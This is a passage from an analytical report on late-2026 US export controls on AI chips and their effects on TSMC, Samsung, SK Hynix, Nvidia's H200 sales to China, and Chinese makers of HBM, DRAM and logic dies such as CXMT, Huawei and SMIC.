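The new rule, which also covers data centres abroad, removed both transistor checks for designers in China and in the five countries newly subject to AI chip licences, such as Singapore. According to 이, it also removed them for designers in Russia and the other countries in US country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The same applies to designers whose ultimate parent company is in any of these countries.

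For these designers, the only way left to rebut the presumption is approved or authorized status. A Singaporean company can apply for approval, but under the January 2025 rule a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China cannot, because BIS reasoned that it could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information. A Chinese designer's foundry therefore needs a licence for each affected chip.

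BIS said the change would give the US government oversight of designers in these countries that use advanced foundries elsewhere. 이 describes the scheme the change was meant to stop, in which Chinese investors set up a company in Southeast Asia, split an AI design into pieces below the transistor limit, and order them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry.

The November rule also settled whether the presumption applied outside China. The January 2025 rule had relied on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing. In his August letter, Moolenaar complained that foundries could not tell whether they could send bare dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks. BIS had evidently not abandoned the foundry rule, since it had extended the application deadline in April. Under the November rule, foundries and OSATs need a licence to export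 the affected chips to any country, according to 이 (2026), in *젠슨황發 美반도체 수출 규제에 삼성·TSCM도 부담*.

BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the measure. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster, so the foundry provisions may still change.

### Why the rule caught phone and car chips

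Many phone and car processors have come under the presumption since January 2025 because foundries make them at 16 nm or below. BIS did not list phones or cars themselves as controlled products. Until November, foundries and packaging companies could clear these processors easily.

Xiaomi's XRING O1, for example, is a phone processor that TSMC makes at 3 nm, with a die of about 109 square millimetres. BIS's formula gives roughly 23 billion transistors and Xiaomi states 19 billion, so the chip is under the transistor limit by either count. But since 19 November, Xiaomi, as a Chinese company, can no longer rely on a packager's confirmation. The reports on the paused shipments do not establish whether they include this chip.

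Chips for televisions and cars are often much simpler. A 16 nm die of 50 square millimetres has about 1.5 billion transistors, 5% of the limit. But if its designer is Chinese, the foundry now has to treat it as a data-centre chip. Morales (2026) pointed out in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* that these processes are a decade old and that foundries can no longer rely on customers' specifications.

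The exemption in BIS's January 2025 rule depended on a chip's transistor count and packager, not on its purpose, so a small AI chip could qualify as well as a phone processor. News reports nevertheless describe the change as the loss of an exemption for chips with non-AI uses. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on the Financial Times, does the same.

### The paused shipments

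On the day the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung had told Chinese customers they would stop some deliveries until the US government granted licences. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) says the newspaper named two Samsung customers, Baidu's chip unit Kunlun and ByteDance. Samsung has not stopped all deliveries to the two companies, and the size of the pause is unconfirmed. The reports mention smartphone processors but do not name the phone makers that ordered them.

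The Straits Times reports that TSMC has halted affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtains a licence. It will generally offer Chinese designers only 28 nm and 40 nm processes, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC told Reuters that it would comply with the new regulations but would not comment on market rumours.

The conditions on 28 nm and 40 nm chips seem to go beyond the foundry rule, whose presumption starts at 16/14 nm. TSMC has reason to be careful while the Sophgo case is open. It is also checking customers' major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes, including for orders through intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. If TSMC had examined Sophgo's orders this closely, it might have noticed that the dies were going to Huawei.

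According to Nikkei Asia, which Faisal cites, TSMC paused shipments to several Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it reviewed them. These pauses may be short if the designers qualify for approved or authorized status.

No licence for the paused orders appears to have become public by early December 2026. According to 박, an industry source told the Financial Times that Washington would probably license chips for consumer phones, but that the wait could seriously disrupt production. Kunlun and ByteDance have less reason to expect licences, because they compete in the market that the controls are meant to restrict.

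### Whether the disruption is worth it

Chinese phone and car companies cannot easily move to TSMC's older production lines. A 28 nm version of a modern phone processor would be far larger and drain the battery quickly, and engineers would need many months to redesign even a simple television chip. BIS expected the January 2025 rule to add 375 licence applications a year, when Chinese designers could still use the transistor checks. It will probably have to process many more now.

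CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* had already criticised the January 2025 rule for reaching beyond AI chips and doubted that BIS had the capacity to enforce it. One of its two authors, Fang-Wei Lin, is a former TSMC lawyer. The paper advised Chinese designers to move their packaging to approved companies outside China. A designer that followed this advice spent money to comply with US rules and lost its access anyway, which gives others less reason to comply.

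The Sophgo case supports the November rule less than it first appears to, because TSMC made those dies before the transistor checks existed, and the dies were about twice as large as the checks would have allowed. It is evidence that a designer may lie to a foundry, but not that the 2025 checks failed.

A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process before 19 November. Reuters could not verify the arrangements, and the chips may have been weak enough to be legal. If they were, BIS has ended a trade in modest AI chips that it had previously allowed, as well as stopping evasion. Chinese designers now need permission even for products below its performance limits.

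That may still be reasonable if the aim is to slow Chinese chip design as a whole, since an engineering team that works with TSMC on a small accelerator gains experience it can use on a larger one. But a designer without access to TSMC or Samsung has to go to SMIC, which then gains a customer and experience from working on that designer's engineering problems.

TSMC and Samsung should both be able to withstand the export controls. Taiwanese analysts expect little damage to the island's chip industry, according to 三立新聞網's *美祭黃仁勳條款管制出口 7台廠影響一次看*, and AI orders from elsewhere keep TSMC's most advanced production lines full. Samsung is more vulnerable because its foundry business is much smaller and has fewer large customers to replace Kunlun or ByteDance.

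BIS could allow much of the harmless trade without reopening the route for AI chips. For example, if it restored the two checks with a limit of 5 billion transistors, foundries could clear 16 nm dies of up to about 170 square millimetres, which would cover many television and car chips. Groq's chip would fail, with more than five times the permitted number of transistors, and so would the hypothetical Shanghai accelerator. Modern phone processors would also fail, but BIS could license each model for its whole production run, examining the design once rather than holding up every shipment.

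## Allied parts inside the Nvidia chips that China buys or rents

Nvidia's H200 accelerator combines a logic die from TSMC with six stacks of HBM3E, so a Chinese company that cannot buy either part separately can get both in a finished American product. In 2026 the US government approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies. The Chinese government let in only a small part of what they could have bought, and by November Nvidia had stopped shipping. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, a practice that US export law largely did not restrict until the rule of 19 November.

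### How a US licence decides allied sales

TSMC makes the H200's logic die in Taiwan on a 4 nm process and packages it with the memory. SK Hynix and Micron have supplied HBM3E memory for the chip, though neither publishes its share. SK Hynix can send its memory to Taiwan without a US licence, and Nvidia then applies for permission to sell the finished H200 to China.

If BIS denies Nvidia a license to sell a chip to China, TSMC and SK Hynix also lose an indirect sale. If BIS grants the license, Chinese customers get six stacks of SK Hynix memory inside the chip that SK Hynix could not sell them separately.

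Such a decision can take effect quickly, as it did with the H20, Nvidia's earlier chip for China. The H20's TPP of about 2,370 was just below the limits of paragraph 3A090.b, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence. Nvidia reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter to April 2025. That month the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence for chips with the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. The US government allowed sales again in August, but Chinese officials had begun to discourage them, and H20 revenue for the quarter to October 2025 was only about $50 million.

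### The January 2026 licensing policy

In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for accelerators below two limits:

TPP < 21,000

total DRAM bandwidth < 6,500 gigabytes per second

The second limit counts all the memory connected to the processor, including ordinary graphics memory outside the package. The H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, which BIS also names as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second, so BIS seems to have set both limits just above that chip's figures. Nvidia's newer B200 is well over both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second.

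The policy applies only to exports from the United States. If Nvidia shipped an H200 directly from Taiwan to Shanghai, BIS would still presume denial. The chips therefore go from Taiwan to the United States before going to China. In the United States, an independent American laboratory has to confirm their specifications, though it may test a sample from each batch. The government also collects a 25% tariff when the chips enter the country, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxes the chips as imports.

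BIS also caps the volume:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% of TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

The cap applies to each product separately, so for the H200 it is effectively a limit on the number of chips. To send 600,000 to China, Nvidia would need to have shipped at least 1.2 million to American users. The US total covers shipments from the product's launch to the date of the application, so the allowance stops growing once American customers move on to newer chips. An accelerator designed only for China, as the H20 was, would have almost no allowance because it would have almost no US sales.

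The licence conditions also exclude military users and require the Chinese buyer to describe its physical security and how it screens its customers. The exporter must list any Chinese companies that will use the chips remotely. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to users not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba, which runs a cloud business and publishes many of its models, from publishing a model trained on licensed H200s. American officials would find it hard to establish which chips Alibaba had used.

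### What Nvidia has to certify about supply

An applicant must certify that its exports will not delay any American customer's order for any of its advanced chips or divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users.

The foundry condition is difficult to meet with newly made chips. An H200 die is 814 square millimetres, and a standard wafer fits about 63, so 600,000 H200s need at least 9,500 wafers. TSMC's 5/4 nm lines, which also make the dies for the B200's generation, were fully booked in mid-2026, so each wafer of H200s used capacity that could have gone to another chip. Nvidia could still argue that the other chip would have gone to a customer outside the United States, and BIS would have little means of checking. H200s already in a warehouse in January do not raise this problem.

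BIS does not mention memory in these conditions. The promise about delays protects Nvidia's American customers if HBM runs short, because it applies whatever the cause of the delay. It does not protect an American company that designs its own accelerators and competes with Nvidia for the same HBM.

### What China received in 2026

By July, BIS had licensed more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first substantial shipments arrived in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*).

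Each approved company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips under its US licence. But Beijing issued import licences case by case, and most of each allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that the chips were supposed to stay in Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them. This is plausible, since Nvidia's eight-chip H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 600,000 chips would need up to about 765 megawatts before cooling.

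That many chips were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If Nvidia had licences for these chips, Washington had already approved their export. Beijing was holding them back to limit China's reliance on American technology, although Chinese technology companies wanted them.

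On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter to 25 October. These were from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. She said Nvidia was no longer shipping them and had included none in its forecast, but gave no reason.

The forecast alone would be weak evidence that sales are over. In August Nvidia also predicted no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*), but the $2.4 billion followed. Kress's statement that shipments had stopped is stronger evidence. Jensen Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November (ABC News, 2026, *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*), and Nvidia does not appear to have announced new shipments since.

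The $2.4 billion in revenue is hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. At an assumed $20,000 to $40,000 per chip, that revenue would cover only 60,000 to 120,000 chips, while the stockpile would be worth at least $12 billion. Nvidia usually counts Hong Kong as part of China in its accounts, so the chips' location probably doesn't explain the gap. Perhaps Nvidia or its distributors still owned most of the chips, or perhaps the two sources overestimated the stockpile. The revenue figure is more reliable, and it fits AsiaOne's report that several major internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each.

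### The HBM inside the H200s

Each H200 has six 24-gigabyte memory stacks totaling 144 gigabytes, of which Nvidia makes 141 available to users. The table values this memory at the third-quarter average DRAM price of $15.20 per gigabyte.

| Quantity | H200s | HBM3E stacks | Value of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent by August | 20,000 | 120,000 | $44 million |
| Implied by $2.4 billion of sales | 60,000–120,000 | 360,000–720,000 | $130–260 million |
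| Reported in Hong Kong in November | 600,000 | 3.6 million | $1.3 billion |
| Ten buyers with 100,000 each | 1,000,000 | 6 million | $2.2 billion |

The stacks in Hong Kong would equal 8 to 12% of the 30 to 45 million that Samsung and SK Hynix probably sold in the third quarter. The stacks that Nvidia sold to China come to 2% at most, so the end of H200 shipments should hardly affect SK Hynix.

The licensed H200 is a bargain for a Chinese buyer, because the complete chip might cost about as much as six smuggled HBM3E stacks, which would come to $24,000 at the Shenzhen broker's price of $4,000 each. Beijing's import limits therefore deny Chinese cloud companies a cheap source of the memory that Huawei's customers are paying smugglers to find. Huawei has no direct use for the memory in an H200, however, because removing it would destroy a working accelerator.

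### Chinese companies that buy abroad

US law applies to a data centre in Singapore, although Beijing's import limits do not. The May 2026 guidance confirmed that the parent-company test still applies to finished accelerators, so a seller needs a licence to supply them to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere outside the United States.

The January policy does not help these subsidiaries. If Alibaba applies for a licence for H200s, BIS will review the application case by case if the chips are for a data centre in Hangzhou, but presume denial if they are for a subsidiary's data centre in Singapore. A Chinese company thus has a better chance of getting a US licence to use the chips in China than in a country friendly to the United States. BIS did not explain this difference in the rule.

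The guidance mainly affected new purchases. Until further notice, genuine data-centre operators that otherwise complied with US export law could keep using and servicing the chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026).

### Chinese companies that rent abroad

Suppose instead that a Malaysian company without Chinese owners buys 5,000 H200s and rents them to ByteDance. ByteDance gets the computing power, but nobody has sold or shipped it a chip. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Before November 2026, US export controls therefore did not stop a data centre from renting chips to a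 customer who could not have imported them. In its new rule, BIS takes a stricter view of some of these past arrangements, but Morrison Foerster calls that view contestable.

Since 19 November, a company that supplies advanced AI chips needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. In H200s, that is:

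12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 chips

This is about 95 eight-chip servers. The limit equals 334 of the stronger B200s, or about 5,070 H20s. The Malaysian company in the example would far exceed it.

A cluster of 758 H200s can still do useful work. Training a model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of training text, so a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, like Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, needs:

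6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Each H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, a reasonable rate for a large training run, the cluster would finish in about eight months. A run of 10²⁶ operations, a scale that leading laboratories had reached by 2025, would take it more than ten years. The threshold therefore leaves Chinese companies enough rented computing power to train modest models and serve many users, but too little to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

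#### Linked data centres

An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading chips over several linked data centres, because BIS adds up their computing power. BIS treats data centres as linked if their operators have networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

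A Chinese company might still rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators, giving it 7,000 chips without any single data centre exceeding the threshold. It could use them to answer users' requests, because each site can run its own copy of a model. Training one model across all ten sites would be much slower and would require connections that could make the sites count as linked.

#### Recommender systems

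The licence requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on a social network or products in an online shop, because BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations, and it means data centres do not have to apply for a licence for an ordinary commercial service.

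But the same accelerators can also train a language model. If a customer switched from recommendations to training, the operator would need a licence from then on, because the rule also covers later changes in use. The operator may not know what its customer is running, however, and BIS knows even less. Requiring operators to record how customers use the chips would make the exemption easier to enforce, but would give customers somewhat less privacy.

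#### The five added countries

Sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but a Malaysian competitor needs one. Both companies need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

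#### Existing contracts and loose HBM

Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they risk losing access to future exports. BIS will review applications case by case, under a rule that it did not write. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

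The data-centre control excludes HBM sold on its own, so SK Hynix does not have to check whether the stacks it sends to Taiwan will go into an accelerator rented to ByteDance. The exclusion probably does little to weaken the control, because memory alone cannot run a model and the finished accelerator is still covered. Korean memory makers could still lose sales indirectly if data centres in Southeast Asia buy fewer accelerators.

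### Evidence that Nvidia systems reached China illegally

The rules on subsidiaries and rentals depend on the chips staying where the seller sent them. On 1 December 2026 Jensen Huang testified to Congress behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China (Deutscher, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China*). In March 2025 Huang had reportedly told Congress there was no evidence of diversion. That same month, Singapore arrested several people on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips.

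Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a cloud provider that bought Nvidia chips. Bloomberg reported in November that Megaspeed had links to a data-centre campus in China that, according to regulatory filings, housed smuggled Nvidia chips. A company controlled by Megaspeed's former majority owner reportedly owns at least some of those chips. Huang denied the central allegation, saying that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

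Huang's admission, as Meeks reported it, is good evidence that diversion has happened, because it was against Nvidia's interest and contradicted his earlier statements. It does not show the scale of the diversion or implicate Megaspeed.

The New York Times reported that Nvidia sold Megaspeed more than $800 million of chips after putting the company on its block list. At the assumed prices of $20,000 to $40,000 each, that would be 20,000 to 40,000 accelerators, at least as many as ByteDance and Tencent had legally received by August. If the report is accurate, Nvidia kept supplying a customer it had reason to distrust, so better screening alone would not have stopped the sales.

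## Chinese-made replacements and the foreign tools behind them

Chinese companies that cannot get Nvidia accelerators or Korean HBM can turn to domestic suppliers. By early December 2026, those suppliers were making a good deal of ordinary DRAM, as well as flash memory close to the best foreign products. They had only just begun to make modern HBM, and their logic dies were about five years behind TSMC's. They still used Dutch, Japanese and American machines for much of this work.

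| Part | Best Chinese product in production | Foreign leaders at a similar level | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAND flash | YMTC's fourth-generation design, early 2025 | 2024 | One year or less |
| Phone memory | CXMT's fastest LPDDR5X, 2025 | 2024 | One year |
| Server memory | CXMT's DDR5, early 2025 | 2022 | Three years |
| HBM | CXMT's HBM3E, November 2026 | 2024 (2022 by reported performance) | Three to four years |
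| Logic die | SMIC's 5 nm-class process, late 2025 | 2020 | Five years |

Starting dates are a poor guide to volume and cost, where the gaps are often wider.

### Ordinary DRAM and flash

CXMT, founded in Hefei in 2016, is widely regarded as the only Chinese company to have mass-produced DRAM, according to Flanders-China's *Chinese DRAM maker CXMT only one to achieve mass production*. *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (林, 2026) reports that the Japanese brokerage Nomura expects CXMT's capacity to reach about 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, up from 280,000 a year earlier. CXMT is aiming for about 600,000 by 2030.

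The industry processes roughly two million DRAM wafers a month. CXMT has perhaps a sixth of that capacity but only 9% of the revenue. It sells almost no HBM, and its chips store less in the same area. Its densest DDR5 chip holds 24 gigabits, compared with 32 for the best Korean and American ones.

Published figures for CXMT's DDR5 yield disagree. TrendForce relayed an analyst's estimate that the yield had risen from 50% to 80%, with a target of about 90% by the end of 2025. The Tom's Hardware article *China's CXMT reportedly delays mass production of DDR5 chips to late 2025* puts it only just above 50% in the middle of that year. CXMT had by then redesigned the chip because of problems at high and low temperatures, so the two figures may describe different versions.

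CXMT can currently tolerate a mediocre yield. Its gross margin was almost 90%, so if it sold its DRAM at the average third-quarter price of $1.90 per gigabit, its production cost was about $0.20 per gigabit. The average price a year earlier, about $0.42, was still about twice that cost.

CXMT's supply deal with Tencent is reportedly worth $3 billion. At the third-quarter average price, that would buy nearly 200,000 terabytes of memory, enough for servers holding about 260,000 accelerators, with one CPU for every two accelerators. Tencent will probably put much of the memory into ordinary servers instead.

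Servers are a harder market for CXMT than phones. Its LPDDR5X matches the data rate of mainstream flagship products from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and a person in the phone supply chain told Yicai that some phones already use CXMT memory reliably. Industry observers quoted in Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026) called servers the next challenge. *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战* (李, 2026) reports that CXMT will present a 32-gigabit DDR5 chip in February 2027 at ISSCC, the main conference on chip design. ISSCC accepts only designs that presenters have built and measured, so the chip exists, but CXMT may be years from selling it in quantity.

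YMTC is closer to the leaders in flash. In early 2025, TechInsights' *China Enters 2025 with Big Memory Breakthroughs* described its newest chip as a big step towards competing with Samsung and Micron. Flash makers add storage mainly by stacking more layers of memory cells on a wafer, which depends more on etching and deposition than on the finest lithography. YMTC makes the cells and the control circuits on separate wafers and bonds them together, a technique that Samsung and SK Hynix have reportedly licensed. Nomura puts YMTC's production capacity at about 200,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, with a target of 500,000 in 2031.

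### Why stacking lowers the yield of HBM

To make HBM, a memory company etches thousands of holes through each DRAM die and fills them with copper. It then grinds the wafer down to a few hundredths of a millimetre, cuts it, and stacks the dies so that the copper connections line up. It can test dies before stacking and discard the bad ones, but thinning and bonding can damage good dies, and one failed layer usually ruins the whole stack. If each layer survives independently with the same probability:

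stack yield = (yield per layer)^(number of layers)

| Yield per layer | 8-high stack | 12-high stack |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |
| 85% | 27% | 14% |

If one layer in ten fails, a manufacturer loses more than half of its 8-high stacks and nearly three-quarters of its 12-high stacks. Experience therefore matters more for taller stacks, which the Korean companies already make.

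A 99% yield per layer is itself hard to achieve. CXMT's HBM3E has eight layers with 3,000 vertical connections in each, according to the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026). If a layer needed every connection to work, a 99% yield would require that no more than about three connections in a million fail. Manufacturers relax this requirement by adding spare connections, which take up some die area.

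### CXMT's first HBM3E

CXMT reportedly began mass-producing HBM2 in 2024, about two years earlier than expected (Tom's Hardware, *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*). Its HBM3 was then delayed to the second half of 2026, according to Mujtaba's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. On 31 August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* was the first to report that the company was making small quantities of HBM3E. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head were testing the memory and could put it in products as early as 2027, according to Reuters' *Chinas CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips the Information reports*.

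The reports in early December that mass production had begun trace back to a Morgan Stanley note of 5 December. The bank's semiconductor team wrote that its checks showed CXMT had started in November, with a yield of about 40%. The Chinese site 快科技 was one of the first outlets to pick this up, in *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026). CXMT does not appear to have confirmed the start, and "mass production" may mean only small volumes. Reuters' sources had said in late October that CXMT would begin "limited production" within two months. On 25 November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) still found no Chinese maker producing HBM in volume.

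Two days before Morgan Stanley's note, Nomura estimated a much lower yield of about 25% after final testing. The brokers may be measuring different stages, though press accounts of their estimates don't settle this. HardverFokusz.hu gives yields of 30% for making the dies and 70% for the later steps, or 21% overall, in line with the 20 to 30% that Reuters' sources gave. If Morgan Stanley's 40% covers only the first stage, applying the same 70% to it gives 28%, close to Nomura's figure.

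The table applies the stack formula to these estimates and to the roughly 70% yield that people in the industry attribute to SK Hynix. The calculations assume that all three yields are for 8-high stacks and that all losses come from the layers.

| Yield of an 8-high stack | Implied yield per layer | 12-high stack at the same yield per layer | Dies used per working 8-high stack |
|---|---|---|---|
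| 25% (Nomura, CXMT) | 84% | 13% | 32 |
| 40% (Morgan Stanley, CXMT) | 89% | 25% | 20 |
| 70% (industry estimate, SK Hynix) | 96% | 59% | 11 |

CXMT could have sold those dies as ordinary memory. At three gigabytes per die and the third-quarter average DRAM price, 20 dies would have brought in about $900, and 32 dies about $1,460. That is expensive for a 24-gigabyte stack, since the same amount of ordinary DRAM would cost about $365. But brokers in Shenzhen were asking $4,000 for smuggled HBM3E, so Chinese chip designers have reason to accept a high price from CXMT.

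They may get slower memory for it. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a Reuters source who said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E in tests. CXMT has sent customers a standard version and another meant to improve the yield. Samsung began mass production of HBM4 in February 2026. *三星HBM4E良率突破70%，第七代AI内存开发进入稳定阶段* (许) reports that the yield of its successor, HBM4E, had passed 70% in reliability tests by the end of June.

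CXMT's yield may improve quickly. The company aims for 50 to 70% by the second quarter of 2027, according to Morgan Stanley. Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly had yields of only 10 to 20% when they started making HBM3E in 2024. Neither company publishes these figures, according to *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* (장, 2026).

#### How much HBM3E CXMT can supply in 2027

Morgan Stanley expects China to produce enough HBM3E in 2027 for about 800,000 accelerators. More than 80% of the AI chips that China ships that year would still lack it, which implies total shipments of over four million.

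CXMT probably has enough wafer capacity to make the memory for 800,000 accelerators. If each accelerator takes six 24-gigabyte stacks, CXMT would need to make 4.8 million stacks, which requires 96 million dies at a 40% yield. A wafer holds roughly 520 dies of 121 square millimetres, so CXMT would need about 15,000 wafers a month, or 4% of its capacity. Even if its dies were twice as large, it would need less than a tenth of its capacity.

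Stacking and packaging look like the tighter constraint. CXMT is spending 17.1 billion yuan on an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, but the plant's completion has slipped from mid-2026 to the end of the year. Until output grows, Chinese accelerator makers will compete for the available memory. In September, Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their prices by 20 to 50% as memory costs rose, according to Reuters reporting that Popa cites.

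### Huawei's own HBM

Huawei announced two memory designs of its own in September 2025, both for the Ascend 950 series. HiBL 1.0 is the cheaper one, for recommender systems and processing a user's prompt. HiZQ 2.0 is for training and generating text, which need more bandwidth (王, 2026, *华为定制HBM方案曝光*).

The Ascend 950 accelerators already carry this memory, according to 东方财富网's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示自研HBM、逻辑堆叠等技术* (2026). The last column shows the earlier limit on text generation for a 70-gigabyte model handling a single conversation.

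| Accelerator | Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1,600 | 23 |
| Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4,000 | 57 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 4,800 | 69 |

The Ascend 950DT's memory comes close to the H200's, but Huawei has not said who makes it. Huawei could have designed the stack and its base die but used DRAM dies from CXMT, a smaller Chinese maker or stocks of foreign dies. The Ascend 950 is therefore weak evidence that China can make all the parts of such a stack.

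Huawei will present a more ambitious design at ISSCC on 16 February 2027. It has 4,096 data lines, twice as many as HBM4, so it can match an HBM4 stack's bandwidth with each line running at half the speed. That could suit a company whose DRAM is slower than Samsung's. Huawei has not published the actual speed, and 王 found no clear link between this design and the memory in the Ascend series.

Huawei bonds five whole wafers together before cutting them into stacks. This allows very dense connections, but Huawei cannot remove bad dies before bonding. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, 59% of the five-layer stacks have no bad die, even with perfect bonding. At 80%, the share falls to 33%. Spare circuits can make some of the other stacks usable.

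Huawei's own designs do not yet seem to cover its needs, since it has asked prospective buyers of the Ascend 960DT to supply their own HBM (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*).

### Logic dies from SMIC

SMIC's main handicap is lithography. TSMC prints the finest layers of its advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. SMIC has to use 193-nanometre deep ultraviolet light and expose some layers several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time. The extra steps take machine time, and each one can add defects or misalign the pattern.

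TechInsights found a 7 nm-class SMIC processor in a Huawei phone in September 2023, five years after TSMC began volume production at 7 nm. In December 2025, at about the time TSMC was starting volume production at 2 nm, TechInsights identified a 5 nm-class SMIC process in another Huawei phone but found it considerably less dense than TSMC's 5 nm process of 2020.

SMIC does not publish its yield for AI chips. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's latest AI processors had risen to nearly 40%, from about 20% a year earlier. At 40%, a wafer with room for 90 large dies gives 36 working ones. Huawei plans to make 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, each with two dies, so SMIC would have to process about 33,000 wafers. If three in ten packaged accelerators fail, it would have to process about 48,000, or 4,000 a month.

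Analysts estimate that SMIC can process tens of thousands of wafers a month at 7 nm and below. Phone processors and other companies' AI chips use part of that capacity, but the estimates suggest that Huawei could get more logic dies if it had the HBM to go with them. Yield still matters, because raising it from 40% to 80% would let Huawei get the same number of working dies from half as many wafers, freeing the other half for other designers.

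Chinese accelerators are also slower than Nvidia's. Huawei rates the Ascend 950 at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 8,000, roughly half the H200's. Huawei compensates by connecting many accelerators, which takes more electricity and networking equipment. The chips are good enough for real customers, and DeepSeek said in early December that it was already using them to serve a substantial part of the traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Serving a model is less demanding than training one, however, because a fault during serving affects only some requests, while a fault during a large training run may force the whole run to stop.

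### Which steps depend on foreign tools

China's chipmakers buy from the same small group of toolmakers as TSMC and Samsung do. Chinese-made tools are good for some manufacturing steps and almost absent for others.

| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese suppliers | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon and Canon (Japan) | SMEE | Older processes, newer machines in trials |
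| Etching and deposition | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | AMEC, Naura, Piotech | Competitive in many steps |
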